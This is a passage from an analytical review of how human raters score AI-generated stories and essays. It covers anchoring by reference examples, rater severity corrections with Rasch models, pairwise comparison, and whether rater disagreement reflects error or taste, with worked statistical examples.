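| 4 | About as good as the reference, with no basic errors |
| 3 | No basic errors, but worse than the reference |
| 2 | Fails one or two basic requirements |
| 1 | Fails more than two, ignores the instruction or has a serious safety problem |

Raters first checked whether each passage met basic requirements, such as fitting the surrounding text and getting facts right. This check determined whether the passage belonged in the top three scores or the bottom two. Raters then compared only the passages without basic errors with the reference.

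The researchers hired 36 experts with a background in writing to rate nine models' responses to 221 tasks of all kinds, and two experts rated each response. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 and Pearson's $r$ was 0.87. By comparison, the EvolvR experts' correlations for single stories averaged 0.55.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kappa and $r$. It also describes 36 experts and uses the same guideline for filling in missing text, but it has 200 tasks and newer models. Two separate rounds of rating are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both coefficients, so the papers probably report the same result. They shouldn't count as two confirmations that the method works.

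It is also unclear how much the reference contributed, because no group of experts rated the same responses without one. The scale may have helped, since a rater can often check whether a passage has basic errors without relying on taste. The nine models also differed widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

An appendix to *HoWToBench* gives lower figures, a kappa of 0.56 and an $r$ of 0.67, for the tasks other than filling in missing text. Those made up 70% of the 221 tasks. If the overall kappa of 0.71 were a weighted average, the remaining 30% would need a kappa of about 1.06, but kappa cannot exceed 1. Pooling several kinds of task can raise agreement above the average. Rechecking the scores may also have raised it. The researchers asked the five experts who had agreed most with the others to check all the scores again, but the researchers don't say whether they calculated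 the 0.71 before or after this check. If it was after, the figure partly measures agreement that the check created.

### How a bad anchor raises agreement

Suppose two raters score four stories whose true quality we know. Before scoring, both raters see the same suggested score for each story. The suggestions are unrelated to the stories, but each rater gives a score halfway between their own opinion and the suggestion.

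| Story | True quality | Rater 1 alone | Rater 2 alone | Suggested score | Rater 1 after | Rater 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The correlation between the raters' scores rises from 0 to 0.67, and the gap between their scores shrinks from two points to one on every story. But each rater's correlation with true quality falls from 0.71 to 0.41. The raters agree more because their scores now contain the same errors, not because either has learned anything about the stories.

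If the suggestions had been exactly right (4, 4, 2 and 2), each rater's correlation with true quality would have risen to 0.89. The correlation between the raters would have risen to 0.60, slightly less than with the meaningless suggestions, so someone who looked only at agreement would choose the meaningless ones.

More generally, let $v_x$ be the variance of each rater's own scores and $v_g$ the variance of the suggestions. If the suggestions are unrelated to the raters' own scores and both raters move halfway, their correlation changes from $r$ to

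$$r' = \frac{r\,v_x + v_g}{v_x + v_g}$$

When the two variances are equal, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

If the suggested score were the same for every story, say 3, then $v_g$ would be 0 and the correlation wouldn't change, but the raters' scores would still move closer together. In the example, they would go from being within a point of each other on none of the stories to being within a point on all of them. Whether an anchor improves agreement therefore depends on how agreement is measured as well as on the anchor.

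Reference examples seldom suggest a score for each new story, but they can still shift raters' scores in the same way. If the only example of a 4 is a quiet story about grief, all the raters may score similar stories a little higher. Their scores then partly reflect how closely each story resembles the example, which can raise agreement even if the resemblance has nothing to do with quality.

### Experiments on the bias

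Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested for anchoring in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. In their study, 77 crowd workers, split into groups, rated chatbots' replies under different conditions. They found increased consistency in the ratings and concluded that anchoring may have caused it. The workers' experience with similar tasks and the time they took also affected consistency.

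In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured how anchoring affects the quality of annotations. Linguists who label the grammar of sentences often save time by correcting the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Berzak and colleagues found that seeing the parser's output biased annotators towards its labels, and that the results were worse than labels people had made without it. The anchored labels also made the parser look more accurate than it was, because they repeated some of its mistakes. A study in which people rate stories would run the same risk if raters saw a language model's scores before giving their own, and researchers then used the raters' scores to test that model.

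A previous text can also cause a contrast effect, the opposite of anchoring, in which the next score moves away from the previous text's quality. Hales and Tokar (1975) found that essays received higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Hughes and Keeling (1984), in *The Use of Model Essays to Reduce Context Effects in Essay Scoring*, gave markers model essays to refer to, but the contrast effects persisted.

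Contrast effects can raise or lower agreement, depending on whether raters read the texts in the same order. If they do, they all overrate a mediocre story that follows a terrible one, and this shared error looks like agreement. If each rater has a different random order, the errors affect different stories and lower agreement. Random order is still better, because the errors then tend to cancel when researchers average the scores.

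Feng and colleagues varied the reference text, but their raters were language models, not people. The raters scored texts from 1 to 10 and were given a reference worth 6 points. Feng and colleagues then replaced the reference with text by one of three language models and checked how well the resulting scores for nine writing models correlated with human scores. The table shows two of the six combinations of scoring model and method, and the average of all six.

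| Who wrote the reference | DeepSeek, simplest method | Gemini, simplest method | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that human references produce significantly higher agreement with people, but the averages are practically identical. The effect on a single program could still be large. Replacing the human references with DeepSeek's raised one of Gemini's correlations from 0.16 to 0.73. Correlations across nine models are noisy, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

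In the *RAVEL* study, a language model had to pick the better of two texts. On one kind of task, it made the same choice as the human experts 92% of the time when it was given a reference, and 56% of the time without one. The reference may have helped the model recognize good writing. But if the experts had rated the texts against the same reference, they and the model would also have shared any errors the reference caused, and part of the 92% would reflect those errors.

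### Anchors from weaker models

In HANNA, stories by the best model, a version of GPT-2, averaged 2.73 across the six criteria, and stories by human writers averaged 3.76. Raters who learn the scale from these stories may give a current model's story a 5 just for staying on topic.

The EvolvR experts' relevance scores are what one would expect if this had happened. The three best models averaged between 4.40 and 4.59, compared with 4.17 for HANNA's human writers. If each average covers 80 scores, the published averages and standard deviations imply that at least half of each model's relevance scores were 5s. The EvolvR model received between 50 and 53 5s, which left little room for a much better model to score higher.

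But the old anchors may not be the reason for the many 5s. Following a short prompt is easy for a modern model, so the experts might have given just as many without HANNA. Their scores were also lower on empathy, where the same three models averaged between 2.64 and 2.84, below the 3.22 that HANNA's workers gave the human writers.

When most scores are 5s, raters match more often, but their scores can no longer separate good stories from excellent ones. The scale in *HoWToBench* has a similar limit because a passage gets a 5 whether it is slightly better than the reference or far better. When experts compared the original human-written references with responses by three language models, they preferred a model's response in 137 of the 1,302 cases, and the researchers made it the new reference. The 10-point scale that Feng and colleagues gave their scoring programs has three scores for texts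 better than the reference (8 to 10) and three for comparable texts (5 to 7).

Newer anchors would restore room at the top of the scale, but they would also change what the scores mean. A story that gets a 4 in the new study might have gotten a 5 in the old one. Researchers who want to compare the two studies can have the new raters score some of the old stories and use the difference between the old and new scores to link the scales.

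Anchors close in quality to the texts may also help raters see small differences. Wang and colleagues' evaluator trained a better model when the comparison stories came from the base model than when they came from HANNA. The resulting models won 64% and 53% of their comparisons with the base model, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that stories by the same model are alike in style, which may have made improvements easier for the evaluator to detect. Nobody has tested whether this applies to human raters.

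### Whether raters need examples

Raters who aren't given reference examples will use their own standards, perhaps based on the first few stories they happen to read, so leaving out the examples doesn't make ratings neutral. If one rater compares a story with published fiction and another compares it with other chatbot stories, the first may give it a 2 and the second a 4 even if they agree about the story.

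Crowd workers may need reference examples most, because *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites evidence that they are more likely to judge generated text by its form than by its content. A fluent story with a nonsensical plot, shown with a coherence score of 2, could teach them to judge coherence separately from fluency. This would raise agreement by improving their judgment of coherence, which is the purpose of calibration.

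An experiment could show whether a set of examples teaches raters something or only makes their scores more alike. Researchers would randomly assign raters to three groups. One group would see no examples, and the other two would see different sets, A and B, each scored by a separate panel. All groups would get the same definitions and score the same new stories, in an order shuffled for each rater.

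The most informative comparison is between raters who saw different examples. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.5 without examples, and the examples only shift scores, as in the formula above with equal variances. Two raters who both saw set A would then correlate at 0.75, but a rater who saw set A and one who saw set B would correlate at only 0.25, because each set adds its own errors. If the examples had taught both groups to judge coherence better, agreement between the groups would also rise.

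The two panels might still share a bias, such as a preference for long stories, which would also raise agreement between them. The researchers therefore need a separate check on validity. They could damage copies of some stories, such as by removing paragraphs, and have different raters score the original and the damaged copy. Feng and colleagues tested their scoring programs in a similar way. They dropped or repeated up to three paragraphs in 50 generated texts and checked whether the scores fell. If raters with examples notice the damage more reliably than raters without, the examples have made their coherence scores more valid.

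Each group would need more than a few raters, since the strictness of three or four unusually strict raters in one group could be mistaken for an effect of the examples. Many studies have smaller panels. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which 39% of papers used one to five evaluators. Validity is also harder to check for surprise or engagement than for coherence, because removing a paragraph doesn't predictably make a story less surprising. For engagement, the researchers could give the stories to ordinary readers who had seen no examples, let them stop whenever they liked, and test which group's scores best predicted how far they read.

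## Harsh and lenient raters, and comparing texts instead of scoring them

Researchers use reference examples to give raters a common standard before scoring starts. They can also correct for different standards afterwards, or ask raters which of two texts is better instead of using a scale.

### When a rater's habits change the ranking

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two rater habits that educational testers have long measured. One is severity, or its opposite, leniency. The other is central tendency, which means keeping scores near the middle of the scale, for example by using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. Other raters favour the extremes, and some use only one end.

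Suppose rater $k$ scores every story $\rho_k$ points too low, and reads a share $w_{mk}$ of model $m$'s stories. The model's average then moves by

$$-\sum_k w_{mk}\,\rho_k$$

If each rater reads the same share of every model's stories, all the averages move by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. If the shares differ, the raters' severity can create a gap between equally good models. For example, two models' stories might both deserve 3.5 on average, while a harsh rater scores them half a point low and a lenient rater half a point high. If the harsh rater reads 70% of A's stories and 30% of B's, and the lenient rater reads the rest, A averages 3.3 and B averages 3.7. That gap of 0.4 is three times the distance between the first and third models in the EvolvR study. Adding more stories would not shrink it if the shares stayed the same.

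Crowding scores toward the middle has a similar effect. A rater who halves every score's distance from 3 also halves the gap between two models but keeps them in order. The order can change if that rater reads most of the best model's stories, because stories that deserve 4.5 get 3.75, which is less than another rater would give to stories that deserve 4.

Even when every rater reads output from every model, differences in harshness don't fully cancel out, because scales have a highest and lowest score. If a lenient rater gives a 5, the highest score, to both good and excellent stories, the ratings don't distinguish between them.

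### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's average score and divides by that rater's standard deviation:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Every rater's scores then have the same average and the same spread, which removes both severity and crowding. But this assumes that the raters read comparable texts. If one rater's average is low because that rater was given worse stories, the formula adjusts the scores as if the rater were harsh.

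For example, suppose that model A's stories deserve a 4 and model B's deserve a 2, and that two equally strict raters give exactly those scores. One reads three stories by A and one by B, and the other reads one by A and three by B, so their average scores are 3.5 and 2.5. After subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores, A leads B by 1.5 points instead of 2. If one rater had read only A and the other only B, both models would average zero after the subtraction, and the real two-point difference would disappear.

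The correction also needs a fair number of texts per rater. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the rater reads only six texts, the rater's average has a standard error of about half a point, and subtracting that average may add more noise than it removes.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, standardised their translators' scores. Their design fits the assumption, because the same three people assessed every system's translation of a given document. But simulations by Riley and colleagues showed that such designs usually gain little from standardising.

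### The many-facet Rasch model

A better method estimates the quality of the texts and the severity of the raters at the same time. The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre published in 1989 and which researchers often use for essay marking, does this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a version of it to human ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. In the notation used here, the chance $P_v$ that rater $k$ gives text $i$ the score $v$ on criterion $c$ follows

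$$\log \frac{P_{v+1}}{P_v} = \theta_i - \rho_k - \delta_c - \tau_v, \qquad v = 1,\dots,4$$

- $\theta_i$: the quality of the text
- $\rho_k$: the severity of the rater
- $\delta_c$: the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if good scores are rare on it
- $\tau_v$: the threshold between the scores $v$ and $v+1$

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. When the right-hand side is zero, the two neighbouring scores are equally likely. Severity now shifts the odds of the next score up, so it has less effect near the ends of the scale. With thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, one extra logit of severity lowers the score of a middling text by 0.9 points and that of an excellent text by about 0.3.

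This example of the adjustment uses those thresholds and six equally difficult criteria ($\delta_c = 0$). A harsh rater (severity 0.5) reads story P, and a lenient rater (severity −0.5) reads story Q.

| | Story P | Story Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over six criteria | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Value of $\theta - \rho$ that predicts this average | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Rater's severity, $\rho$ | 0.50 | −0.50 |
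| Estimated quality, $\theta$ | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Average expected from a rater of zero severity | 3.91 | 3.41 |

Q scored higher, but P is the better story after the model adjusts for who rated each one. The calculation uses only each story's average score, not its scores on individual criteria. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists this property, the sufficiency of sum scores, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. If the criteria had been harder, with a $\delta_c$ of 0.5, the same average from the same rater would have implied a quality half a logit higher.

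Estimating raters' severity requires texts that several raters have read. Adding 1 to a rater's severity and 1 to the quality of every text that rater read leaves the equation unchanged, so without shared texts, low scores fit a harsh rater and a batch of bad texts equally well. If raters A and B share some stories, and B and C share others, the model can still compare A with C through B.

The equation also assumes that a rater is equally harsh towards everything. A variant gives each rater their own thresholds, which captures crowding because a rater who avoids extreme scores has thresholds that are far apart. Neither version corrects for a rater's preference for one model's style. That would require an extra term for each pair of rater and model, and estimating those terms takes much more data.

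### What the correction does to real ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected in 2020 from 15 trained raters, who scored news summaries from 19 sources. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment for rater harshness, two language models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking misrepresented the language models because some had harsher raters than others.

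This evidence is weaker than it looks. The authors fitted a separate Rasch model to each source because the data could not support a single model that included source as a term. Separate fits may have different zero points and units, so they may order the sources differently from the raw scores for reasons unrelated to rater severity. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so differences in severity mostly cancel out in the raw scores. The authors call the analysis a proof of concept.

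Differences in severity seem to be larger among some kinds of rater than others. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, the large, experienced pools that score school tests show few large effects, whereas studies of AI often rely on a handful of people hired for one project, so one or two unusual raters can have a large effect. Language models vary even more. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice exam essays by Brazilian students. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although the models' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On a set of American essays, the models' severity spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

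Sunkavalli also tested correcting each model's scores for their difference from human scores on 30 to 100 essays. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a cut-off fell from 56% to 10%. The correction removed each model's general offset from human scores but not its disagreements with people about single essays.

### Teachers marking students and ChatGPT

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of teachers marking machine-written essays, though it is now mainly of historical interest. For each of 90 topics from an online forum where students ask for feedback on their essays, it compared a student's essay with one from ChatGPT using GPT-3.5 and one using GPT-4. During an online training course, 111 German secondary-school teachers each scored six randomly assigned essays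 from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, without knowing who had written them. The students' essays averaged 3.69, GPT-3.5's 4.36 and GPT-4's 4.68, and the order was the same on every criterion. Both models scored significantly higher than the students on all seven criteria, but GPT-4 scored significantly higher than GPT-3.5 on only three.

The teachers probably differed in severity, but random assignment spread the harsh and lenient ones over all three sources, and no teacher gave more than six of the 658 ratings. Differences in severity are therefore fairly unlikely to have distorted the average rating for each source.

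Herbold and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which is equivalent to the consistency ICC for an average of several raters. It was between 0.89 and 0.97 for every criterion and source, which they call excellent agreement. Agreement that high would be remarkable for teachers who had received a half-hour questionnaire and no practice. Alpha also requires the same raters to rate every essay, but each of these essays had between one and three ratings from a changing set of teachers.

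The paper's own effect sizes point to much lower agreement. An effect size here is the gap between two sources' averages divided by a standard deviation. The published ones are about 35% larger than the published averages and standard deviations of the ratings imply. This makes sense if Herbold and colleagues first averaged the ratings of each essay, since averaging removes noise and reduces the spread. The amount of shrinkage then shows how much noise there was. Let $R_1$ be the reliability of one teacher's rating. The variance of the essay averages, as a share of the variance of single ratings, is

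$$R_1 + 0.43\,(1 - R_1) = \frac{1}{1.35^2} = 0.55$$

where 0.43 is the average of one divided by the number of ratings per essay. The solution is an $R_1$ of about 0.2. Had single teachers been as reliable as an alpha of 0.95 for two or three raters implies, the effect sizes would have been only 3% or 4% larger. An average of 111 teachers with a single-rater reliability of 0.2 would have a reliability of 0.97, so the published alphas could have come from a calculation that treated all 111 as having read every essay. This is a reconstruction from rounded figures, but it suggests a familiar pattern, in which the teachers ranked the three sources reliably and agreed little about single essays.

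More recent studies have used fewer, better-prepared raters. In *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, from 2026, two trained raters scored all the texts from a course in which students wrote with and without AI. Neither rater knew which condition a text came from. Their absolute-agreement ICCs for writing quality were 0.83 to 0.85. If those are for the average of the two raters, the reliability of a single rater was 0.71 to 0.74. Because students wrote all the texts, the study does not repeat Herbold's comparison between people and machines.

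### Choosing the better of two texts

A rater's severity does not affect which of two stories they pick as the better one. In the Rasch equation, severity is the term $\rho_k$, which is the same for both texts and cancels in the difference between them. Comparison may also help when one of the raters is a language model. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* reports that GPT-4 ranked exam answers as reliably as trained examiners did, but that when it gave points to sets of five answers, agreement was slightly lower in teams that included it than in all-human teams.

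The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed measuring by comparison in 1927. Most researchers now convert the choices into a scale with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

A computer finds the values of $\theta$ that make the observed choices most likely. If story A beats story B in three comparisons out of four, A is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ logits ahead. If B does equally well against C, the model puts A 2.2 logits ahead of C and gives A a 90% chance of beating C, even if nobody has compared the two. Raters therefore don't have to compare every pair of texts. The scale has no fixed zero, so it can't show whether any of the stories is good, only which are better.

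Studies of writing often ask readers to grade the difference between two texts instead of only choosing one. In *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026), five readers compared 30 pairs of blog posts that people had written with two different AI assistants. For each pair, they answered 19 questions, such as which post was more enjoyable, on a five-point scale from one post to the other, with a tie in the middle. Graded answers give more information than a simple choice, but they bring back some differences in how people use a scale, because one reader's "slightly more" may be another's "more".

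The usual reliability measure for comparisons is scale separation reliability:

$$\text{SSR} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error of the } \hat\theta_i}{\text{variance of the } \hat\theta_i}$$

If the estimates have a variance of 1.25 and the average squared standard error is 0.25, SSR is 0.8. SSR measures how well the study has separated the texts, not how far the raters agree. More comparisons per text shrink the standard errors and raise SSR, even if the raters often contradict each other. When two stories are one logit apart, each rater picks the better one 73% of the time, and two raters make the same choice only 61% of the time.

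SSR can also be much too high when a program chooses the pairs as the study goes along. Such adaptive designs match texts that seem close in quality, because a one-sided contest adds little information. If raters chose at random, some texts would still win their first few comparisons, and the program would match them with other lucky winners. Those that won again would be rated even higher for beating apparently strong opponents. The estimates would spread out like the chain from A to C, but the standard errors don't account for how the program picked the opponents. In simulations published in 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment found that adaptive pairing could produce a high SSR from random judgements. A safer check is to have two separate groups of raters judge the same texts, fit the model to each group's choices and correlate the two sets of estimates.

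### Does comparison produce more agreement?

The EvolvR project is built on the idea that raters agree more when they compare texts than when they score each one separately. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues write that comparisons showed "significantly higher rating consistency" than single scores in human data. The published version omits that sentence from its introduction but keeps the analysis behind it in an appendix. Wang and colleagues measured how well HANNA's crowd workers agreed on the scores of single stories and on the difference between two stories' scores. The last column below gives the width of the 95% interval around each criterion's ICC in the original HANNA paper.

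| Criterion | Single scores | Score differences | Change | Width of HANNA's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.484 | 0.590 | +0.106 | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.504 | 0.567 | +0.063 | 0.47 |
| Surprise | 0.547 | 0.586 | +0.039 | 0.21 |
| Empathy | 0.570 | 0.578 | +0.008 | 0.16 |
| Engagement | 0.565 | 0.573 | +0.008 | 0.21 |
| Complexity | 0.607 | 0.595 | −0.012 | 0.15 |

Agreement was higher on differences between scores for five of the six criteria. But each worker scored one story at a time, and the researchers calculated the differences, so the table can't show that people judge more consistently when they compare stories.

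Subtraction by itself does not even raise a correlation. For two raters' scores $x$ and $y$ on $N$ stories,

$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i - x_j)(y_i - y_j) = 2N\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})$$

The same factor of $2N$ appears in the variances and cancels, so Pearson's $r$ over all possible differences equals the $r$ of the original scores. The two invented raters from the first table, with a pooled $r$ of 0.65, would also get 0.65 on differences. The gains must come from the coefficient, which Wang and colleagues don't name, or from the choice of pairs. For example, if they favoured pairs with very different scores, agreement would rise because such pairs are easier.

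Severity is a likely explanation. If the same worker scored both stories, the worker's severity cancels out of the difference between the scores, and a coefficient that counts severity as error would then go up. Coherence and relevance had by far the largest gains, and their wide intervals in HANNA were a possible sign of differences in severity. Severity would explain the whole gain for coherence if it made up 18% of the variance in single scores, and a severity correction would then have brought the same benefit.

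The EvolvR evaluator learned more from pairs of stories than from single ones. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with HANNA's human scores, against 0.52 for a version trained on single stories. The correlation was still 0.60 when the evaluator was given the same story twice and had nothing to compare, so most of the advantage came from training on pairs rather than from seeing a second story during scoring.

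Song and colleagues tested the claim with professional translators, who assessed translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of the two. The same three translators judged each translation under all three methods. The researchers converted all the results into preferences (first better, second better or tied) so that Krippendorff's alpha measured the same thing for each method.

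| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Choosing between translations produced hardly any more agreement than assessing them separately. Marking errors side by side produced more, at least for English–German, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of comparison raised the experts' agreement significantly. The translators did the single assessments in 2023 and the comparisons in 2024, so practice may account for some of the gain.

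Comparing translations did make each translator more consistent. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, a translator marked it in both translations 27% of the time when seeing them separately and 67% of the time when seeing them side by side. But the figure also rose to 47% for translations that had not appeared together, which again suggests that practice or greater alertness contributed. Choosing the better translation ranked systems nearly the same way as marking errors, at about two-thirds of the cost.

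The alphas are low partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Agreement on comparisons, like agreement on scores, depends on how much the texts differ in quality.

There is less evidence for stories, and it is no more encouraging. The creative professionals in Gurung and Lapata's study compared chapters directly and still agreed only a little, though the chapters were again very similar. Length may also make agreement harder, because a reader comparing two stories has to remember the first while reading the second. In the translation study, agreement on side-by-side comparisons was highest for the shortest segments, and even the longer ones were only a few sentences. To test whether comparison improves agreement, researchers could have the same readers score the stories in some pairs separately and compare other pairs directly, in random order, and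 then convert the scores into preferences as Song and colleagues did.

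## Whether disagreement is error or taste, and why it matters for training

Calibration, severity corrections and side-by-side comparison can each reduce disagreement, but readers still score the same story differently. Each story may have a true score that raters miss by random amounts because they get tired, misread a sentence or hesitate between a 3 and a 4. Or competent readers may value different things, so that one reader's 5 and another's 2 are both accurate reports of how much each values the story.

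Averaging over raters removes disagreement that comes from error, but if raters differ in taste, the average may not match any reader's preferences. The two kinds of disagreement usually look the same in a single round of scores from a few raters.

### Asking the same readers again

Having raters score the same stories again some weeks later, as suggested earlier for empathy, can separate the two. One rater's scores vary for three reasons. Let $t$ be the variance from quality that all raters see, $d$ the variance from the rater's own lasting reactions to particular stories, and $u$ the variance from passing noise that would be different next time. The expected correlations are

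$$r_{\text{two raters}} = \frac{t}{t+d+u}, \qquad r_{\text{same rater twice}} = \frac{t+d}{t+d+u}$$

The share of the variance that comes from lasting personal reactions is the correlation between a rater's first and second scores for the same texts, minus the correlation between raters. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.5. If each rater's first and second scores also correlate at 0.5, all the disagreement is noise. If they correlate at 0.9, 40% of the variance comes from lasting personal reactions and 10% is noise.

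Raters who remember their first scores will look more consistent than they are, so the gap between the two ratings should be long. Consistent scores also don't always reflect taste, because a reader who doesn't notice irony will misjudge the same satire both times.

Story studies rarely have the same rater score a text twice, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated scores from their four experts. The translators often marked an error in one translation and missed it in another, which suggests that one person's judgments can vary a lot.

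### Schools of thought among essay readers

Differences in taste can also show up as groups of readers who agree with one another. If half the readers in a large panel care only about ideas and half only about wording, and good ideas and good wording are unrelated, ratings might correlate at 0.6 between readers in the same half and at 0 between readers in different halves. The average correlation would be about 0.3, which could also occur in a panel where everyone applies the same standard with a lot of noise, so distinguishing the two panels requires looking at the pattern of correlations between pairs of readers.

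Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, looked for such a pattern. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale, and deliberately let the readers use their own standards. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine.

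That last figure is famous, but it adds little information beyond the correlation. If each reader's grades had a standard deviation of two points, a correlation of 0.31 would leave a standard deviation of about 1.7 points among the grades for a single paper. With 53 grades per paper, the highest and lowest would typically be about 7.5 points apart, so nearly every paper would receive most of the grades on the scale.

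The researchers then used factor analysis, which usually groups test questions that people answer alike, to group readers who graded alike. They found five "schools of thought" besides a substantial core of agreement about general merit. Haswell (2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor in *Paul B. Diederich?*, a review of Diederich's collected papers.

This is good evidence that some disagreement about writing is systematic, but the schools explain only a modest part of it. More than half the variability came from a category that combines random error with individual readers' lasting preferences. If agreement among readers accounts for about 31% of the variance, the schools account for less than 20%.

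The schools also did not simply follow professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If lawyers shared a distinct taste, they should have agreed best with other lawyers. A simpler explanation is that the English teachers' grades were less noisy, which raises their correlations with everyone's.

In a small study, readers can appear to form groups by chance. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) had applied the same approach to 20 readers and 38 essays. They found a large general factor and three weak group factors, and warned that the groups could be due to chance. The 1961 study had far more readers and essays, so its groups are more credible. One could check them further by splitting the essays in half and seeing whether the same readers group together in both halves.

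A highly reliable average doesn't show whether disagreement is error or taste either. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average grade from 53 readers whose grades correlate at 0.31 has a reliability of 0.96. A second panel with the same mix of readers would give almost the same averages, whether the individual grades differed because of noise or because the panel contained groups with different tastes.

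### Looking for groups among four experts

The correlations from the EvolvR panel allow a limited version of the same test. Suppose four experts all measure one true quality, with different amounts of noise. The correlation between two experts is then the product of their separate correlations with the true quality, and it follows that

$$r_{AB}\,r_{CD} = r_{AC}\,r_{BD} = r_{AD}\,r_{BC}$$

Charles Spearman used this relation to test whether one general ability could explain scores on several mental tests. If experts A and B shared one taste and C and D shared another, the first product would be much larger than the other two. The table gives these products, calculated from the experts' published correlations for single stories.

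| Criterion | AB × CD | AC × BD | AD × BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Empathy | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Surprise | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Engagement | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The products are similar for most criteria. The largest gap, 0.12 for complexity, is about twice the standard error expected with 80 stories. Among 18 gaps, one that large is unsurprising, so there is no clear sign that the panel split into two pairs.

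This doesn't show that the disagreement was noise, because the products would also match if each expert had a different personal taste. An expert whose taste differed from that of the other three would look exactly like one who scored carelessly. Expert B, who agreed least with the others about surprise, could have had different taste or scored carelessly.

### Estimating what each reader values

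Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, try to measure taste directly. They combine five public collections, including HANNA, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and describe each story by 17 features that a program can calculate, such as sentence length, vocabulary, emotional tone and variety of themes. Their starting point is that reader $j$ values story $i$ according to a weighted sum of its features:

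$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_f w_{jf}\, x_{if}$$

To estimate the weights, they take every pair of stories that a reader scored differently and train a program to predict the reader's preference from the differences in features. They use how much each feature helps the prediction as an estimate of its weight. They then group the readers into two clusters by these weights.

One cluster consists mostly of ordinary readers and gives more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other consists mostly of literary experts and gives more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. The clustering used no information about who was an expert, so Marco and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reader have different, stable priorities.

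However, the clusters largely coincide with the collections, and each collection has its own readers and stories. A feature can help predict preferences only if the stories differ on it. In *Art or Artifice?*, the *New Yorker* stories had an average emotional tone of −0.12, while GPT-3.5's were more positive, at 0.74. An expert who preferred the *New Yorker* stories for any reason would appear to care about tone. In the collection with the most ordinary readers, the human and machine texts differed less in tone, at 0.22 and 0.56.

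The students who scored the Ignatius J. Reilly stories are better evidence, because they all judged responses to one prompt and still split between the two clusters. But each student read only 13 stories, too few to estimate 17 weights with much confidence. The decisive experiment would give the same readers two collections and check whether each reader's weights were similar in both.

### Experts and other readers

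Marco and colleagues also calculated how often readers favoured the machine-written texts in four of the collections.

| Readers | Machine writer | Human writer | Machine text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | A small fine-tuned model | Film-database contributors | 57.6% |
| 10 writing students | 12 language models | Writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | GPT-4 | Novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
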